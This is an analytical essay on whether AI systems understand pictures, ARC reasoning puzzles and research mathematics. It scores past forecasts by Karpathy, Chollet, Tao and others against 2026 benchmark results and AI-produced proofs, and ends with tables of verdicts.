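*Mirage Probes* (2026) trains probes to detect when an individual answer doesn't depend on the picture. It labels its examples by comparing the model's answers with and without the picture. The paper acknowledges that this label is only a proxy. A model that uses a picture of an ordinary kitchen may give the same answer as one that guesses.

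### The scores

Karpathy was right about the systems of his time, including the one he was about to build. He gave no date when he wrote "very, very far," but GPT-4 explained his example within eleven years, sooner than those words suggest. He was mostly wrong about what it would take. Much of the progress came from more data and better learning algorithms, and the models learned what scales do and how people feel about their weight largely from text, without physical experience. Bar-Hillel had made much the same mistake about translation.

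| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2012: getting the joke takes knowledge of physics and of other minds | A full explanation has to state that knowledge, so no result could contradict this | Not checkable |
| Karpathy, 2012: computers are very, very far from understanding such a picture | The captioning systems of 2014 missed whole events; a model explained his example in 2023 | Aged well in part |
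| Karpathy, 2012: more data and a cleverer algorithm won't be enough | They took models most of the way | Aged badly |
| Karpathy, 2012: computers may need embodiment | Models without bodies answer many questions about pictures | Aged badly |
| New York Times, 2014: the software sometimes mimics human levels of understanding | About a quarter of the best captions matched people's, but copying did nearly as well | Aged well in part |
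| Vinyals and colleagues, 2014: captioning needs a language model as well as visual understanding | Borrowed captions came second on the main scores without one | Aged badly |
| Vinyals and colleagues, 2014: learned systems will pull further ahead as data grows | They replaced hand-designed ones | Aged well |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 2015: coarse scene understanding and word statistics are enough for reasonable captions | Copying from similar pictures was enough for high scores | Aged well |
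| The shorter version: captioning never needed understanding | True of the automatic scores, unproven for captions as good as people's | Aged well in part |
| Zitnick and colleagues, 2016: question answering may turn out to have shortcuts too | Models answer many benchmark questions without the pictures | Aged well |

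## Current cases: ARC puzzles and research mathematics

Deep Blue's programmers supplied its knowledge of chess by hand, and AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that successes like these are poor evidence of intelligence, because designers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance by using enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for.

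In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is high when the test cases differ a lot from the practice cases. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task (skill 1) with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.2 units of relevant knowledge. The one that needs 0.1 units of experience scores 0.6/0.3 = 2, and the one that needs 1.0 scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Chollet's exact definitions depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which nobody can calculate in general, so he also published a practical test.

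### A puzzle nobody has practised

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle has two or more example pairs of input and output grids, and at least one test input. The solver gets two attempts to produce the missing output. Every puzzle follows a different rule. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only concepts that children usually grasp by the age of four, such as what counts as a single object and how to count a few objects.

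Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, but this invented puzzle works the same way. Numbers stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 · · | · · · | · 4 · | · · · | 6 · 7 |
| Middle | · · · | · · · | · 4 · | · 4 · | 1 · · |
| Bottom | · · 5 | 3 · 5 | · · · | · 4 · | · · · |

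In both examples, each coloured cell falls until it lands on the floor or on another cell. A solver might guess two other rules, but each fits only one example. If the output just showed each column's colour in the bottom row, example 1 would fit, but example 2 would have a single 4 instead of two. If the whole picture slid down until some part of it touched the bottom, example 2 would fit, but nothing would move in example 1 because the 5 is already at the bottom. In the test, the 7 drops two rows, and the 6 and the 1 drop one row each. The answer has an empty top row, "6 · ·" in the middle and "1 · 7" at the bottom.

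### From 3% to 95.8%

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the version tested on three quarters of the public practice puzzles.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static grids with interactive environments in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. The first score in the table below comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the launch score for the interactive test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The November 2026 scores come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2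 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the open competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a setup built for ARC | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models at launch | under 1% |
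| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

People can solve all of these puzzles. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100% on ARC-AGI-2, because between two and ten people attempted each puzzle.

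### Guess, check and revise

Chollet and colleagues attribute much of the progress in 2025 to what they call refinement loops, in which a program proposes a rule, applies it to the examples, and uses the errors to propose a better one. In the small puzzle above, the program might start with "show each column's colour in the bottom row", find that this fails on example 2, and revise the rule to "cells fall". This works because the examples let the program check a rule without knowing the answer to the test.

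The company Poetiq built such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle. Models also do something similar inside their own reasoning, proposing a pattern, finding that it fails and trying again. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens (pieces of words), while its Deep Think version used 138,000.

The scores are harder to interpret because the setups differ. An adapted setup that only lets a model keep its notes from one move to the next is like giving a person a sheet of paper. But if the setup contains hints about the kind of puzzle, it is closer to Deep Blue's opening book, and some of the skill belongs to the people who wrote the hints. So I put more weight on the standard scores of 79% and 70.3% than on the 100%.

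Some very small networks also do surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000. It starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, yet it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. Neither network can do anything except grid puzzles, so much of ARC-AGI-1 does not require general intelligence. By Chollet's own formula, though, CompressARC's 20% is impressive because the network had almost no experience.

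### A new form of overfitting

A model overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of the general pattern, and then does badly on new ones. ARC Prize guards against this by keeping its test puzzles private. But Chollet and colleagues believe that reasoning models have bypassed this precaution without access to the private puzzles. If the public and private puzzles are similar enough, a model trained on many public ones can adapt what it learned to the private ones.

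Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from their own check of Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. Its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers have in ARC. Its training data must have included a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show that the model already had the answer to the puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such familiarity helps or tell whether anyone intended it.

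Chollet warned in 2019 about skill gained this way. He designed ARC so that nobody could prepare for it, but people can, at least partly. A score of 95.8% in 2026 therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the same score would have in 2019.

A model can also get the right grid from the wrong rule. Melanie Mitchell, who had criticised AlphaGo's narrowness in 2016, and her colleagues tested this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) by asking models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. On text versions of some simple ARC-style puzzles, the best models were as accurate as people, but their stated rules relied more often than people's on superficial features that happened to work. When the researchers showed the puzzles as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, although the models still often stated the right rule. Judging the models by accuracy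 alone would therefore overestimate their reasoning on text and underestimate it on pictures. All of those models are more than a year old, and ARC's official score still counts only the grids.

### What a high score was supposed to show

In 2019 Chollet argued that ARC could measure a human-like form of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. After o3's success in December 2024, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said AGI would be here once it became "simply impossible" to create tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard.

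The new criterion arrived along with the high score, which looks a lot like moving the goalposts. But Chollet and his colleagues then did what fair critics should do. They built the next test and published it before any machine could pass it, and when scores rose, they conceded in a January 2026 report that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence". The report also says that only engineering stood in the way of high accuracy on the first two sets, and Astra's 95.8% ten months later bears this out.

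They have also kept to the 2024 criterion. By that standard, the remaining gap on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup means that AGI has not arrived. But nobody can prove that the criterion has been met, because a designer who can't think of a suitable task this year may think of one next year. The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied several definitions to systems from 2024 and 2025, and found that only one based on performance counted them as AGI. Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns, such as Chollet's, did not.

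### Forecasts about mathematics

Simon's 1957 forecasts covered mathematics as well as chess. He and Newell expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but none had done so by 1967. In 1996, a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP derived one equation from another by fixed rules until it reached the one it needed. So a narrow program had already solved at least one open problem without general intelligence.

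Roger Penrose, the physicist the chess positions are named after, argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computation can reproduce mathematical understanding. Like Lucas, he based this on Gödel's theorem. Both arguments are hard to audit because neither identifies a theorem that a machine will never prove.

More modest forecasts are easier to check. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a June 2026 IEEE Spectrum article about the mathematician Terence Tao, who envisaged large collaborations with "humans claiming the creative parts" and AI doing most of the technical work. That was reasonable given AI's record at the time. The previous year, a team had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight.

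A harder test, First Proof, was under way by then. Eleven mathematicians had taken ten research problems from their own unpublished work and given AI a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that an internal OpenAI model probably solved at least five. Neither the problems nor the solutions had been online, so the model could not have retrieved the answers.

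### The proofs of 2026

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes. The conjecture, which a single counterexample can refute, is that if a certain quantity calculated from a system of polynomial formulas is a nonzero constant, then other polynomial formulas can undo the system.

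In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results in fields from coding theory to group theory. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens.

AI then solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for the first time. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on it on August 28 and had a proof within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

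On October 6 OpenAI released a much larger batch, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal frontier model. The release contained 722 papers, by the count in The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
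| Solved completely | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | another 27% |
| With a complete computer-checkable proof | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% |
| Proofs withdrawn within days | 3 |

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. An average result took roughly three hours of computing, worth perhaps $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

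### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s that makes the function zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If the conjecture is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, can be off by at most 1.1 million.

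In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Like Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess, this was a statement about the present, and it would have held as a forecast for only about three months.

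On November 20 Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, 17 million lines long and written in Lean. Lean is a programming language for proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
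2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

None of these checks requires anyone or anything to understand the argument. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

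I think the October batch is better evidence about machine understanding than this famous proof, because Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to say how much of the understanding was his. A proof that follows from one prompt leaves far less room for a person to have supplied the ideas.

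### Are these mostly counterexamples?

A skeptic could play down the results by arguing that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to refute a general statement, and checking a candidate is often routine, so a machine can try a huge number of candidates, much as Deep Blue tried moves. A proof, by contrast, has to cover every case, and there are usually infinitely many.

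The October batch doesn't fit this idea. By Leech and colleagues' count, most of its 372 results are general proofs and only 78 are counterexamples.

So the idea is wrong, at least for that batch, which removes the easiest explanation of how the machines could have succeeded without understanding the mathematics. They may still have found their general proofs by some kind of search.

### "Always going to be susceptible"

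In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the physicist Adam Frank (2026) calls the results an achievement, "full stop", but argues that they shouldn't surprise us because mathematics, like chess, follows formal rules. He says it was "always going to be susceptible" to machines that are good at applying such rules step by step. He argues that most of science is different because scientists have to deal with a messy physical world.

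This dispensability claim was made after the event, and it repeats Searle's mistake about chess. Formal rules determine whether a step is allowed, but not which step to take. If each step of a 100-step proof offers 20 choices, there are about 10¹³⁰ sequences to try. The rules of logic were the same in 1960, when machines could prove very little. If "applying rules" covers whatever the machines now do, the argument becomes Gelernter's about the calculator, and its premise about the machine needs separate support.

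A stronger version of Frank's case starts from the fact that a formal proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can easily check which. A system can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, credits AI's success in mathematics to plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. The case is stronger still because Chollet and colleagues published much the same explanation in January, before the big results. They wrote that AI could reliably take over any field with enough written knowledge and a way to check answers, with "no new science needed".

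I find this a persuasive explanation of why AI succeeded in mathematics before biology. It doesn't show that the machines lack understanding, because quick and accurate feedback also helps people learn to understand things.

### Answers and solutions

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) gives the most careful argument against saying that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. Now a machine can produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think OpenAI supplied an answer but not the solution mathematicians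 wanted.

Mathematicians held this standard before the September 2026 result, which makes it less suspicious as a way of denying that the machine did the task. De Toffoli and Duede cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston on the importance of understanding, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's explanation that a proof of this problem matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

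Tao (2026) had worried about this outcome only days before, on September 3. He pointed out that engineers simulate fluids well without a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so its value lies mainly in the ideas people develop while solving it. An AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. An open letter from leading mathematicians, which Frank quotes, likewise calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

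But De Toffoli and Duede are mainly concerned with whether people understand the proof, not whether the machine does. A mathematician who writes badly may still understand a theorem. The unreadable draft of the Riemann proof is evidence against Claude's understanding only to the extent that someone who understands an argument should be able to summarise it.

The other proofs vary in how well people have digested them. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from November on this measure. The best digested is a readable proof that a frictionless fluid can break down without any outside force. A similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations ranks second. Its general strategy is clear (build an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby), but the write-up needs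 more work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranks last.

Tao (2026) could explain in a few sentences the central idea of an earlier result about fluids driven by a smooth outside force. The proof keeps adding small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each ripple until it takes over, just in time for the next one. The idea goes back to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Alpöge's co-author Tristan Buckmaster explained it to Tao by phone. Nobody seems to have tested whether the model could have explained it.

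There is reason to doubt the explanations that models write. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof published with it. The theorem still holds, but the written proof doesn't explain the argument that the computer checked.

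### Alien intelligence, or just intelligence?

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell considers AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms. She wants researchers to study it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, and the discussion returns to a mathematical horse from the early 1900s. Her best argument is that very different processes can produce the same right answer but will fail in different places. KataGo's rings and the superficial rules in her ARC study are good examples.

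Clever Hans is a less convincing parallel for open problems, because he read the answer from the face of a questioner who knew it. When OpenAI's model received an open problem in a single prompt, nobody knew the answer, so the questioner could not have given it away. The parallel is a little more convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, where an expert gave months of guidance.

The defenders' best argument starts from the same fact. An open problem has no stored solution, so Block's list machine could never have solved hundreds of them, as these systems have. The results also span many branches of mathematics, and the Riemann proof appears to draw on much of modern number theory. Applying a large body of knowledge to cases that nobody has worked out before is a central part of what understanding means here. The systems can also do related tasks. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil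 of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

In terms of the evidence formula, the defenders think a system without understanding would be very unlikely to do all this, and nobody has yet found a shortcut that makes it likely. I think they are right that the models partly understand mathematics. Their case is weaker if they mean that the models understand it as mathematicians do. The model failed on about nine tenths of the problems in the October batch, though most mathematicians would do far worse. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of its attempts for only ten of the results. Outsiders also can't use probes on the model, because it is unreleased.

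Two further abilities, posing problems and building theory, remain largely untested. People chose the roughly 4,000 problems in the October batch, as they had chosen the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. If machines began to pose problems that mathematicians found worth years of work, it would be hard to maintain that they only answer questions. As for theory, mathematicians often value a proof for a new concept that turns out to be useful elsewhere. The Riemann proof may contain such concepts, but nobody can tell until people have extracted its ideas.

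### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | No such proof by 1967 | Aged well in part |
| Penrose, 1994: no computation can reproduce mathematical understanding | No proof by a machine would be enough | Not checkable |
| Chollet, 2019: ARC can measure human-like fluid intelligence | High scores that come from preparation or from the wrong rules | Aged well in part |
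| Chollet, 2024: AGI is here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | None, because it is a definition | Not checkable |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026: only engineering stands in the way of high accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Scores that stop rising | Aged well |
| Chollet and colleagues, January 2026: AI can reliably take over fields with enough knowledge and checkable answers | Repeated failure in such a field | Aged well in part |
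| Tao's forecast, June 2026: people will do the creative parts | Important new ideas from a machine without human guidance | Aged well in part |
| AI is mainly good at counterexamples | A large batch of results that are mostly general proofs | Aged badly |
| De Toffoli and Duede, September 2026: AI has answered the Navier–Stokes question without solving the problem | An explanation of OpenAI's proof that mathematicians can use elsewhere | Not checkable yet |
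| Frank, October 2026: mathematics was always open to machines that follow rules | Transfer, explanation or new theory that rule-following doesn't account for | Not checkable until he says what rule-following excludes |
| Mitchell, 2026: AI works by non-human mechanisms | Probes and interventions that find the same steps as in people | Not checkable yet for the systems behind these proofs |
| The defenders, 2026: the models understand mathematics | Failure to explain their proofs, or to adapt them when a condition changes | Aged well in part |
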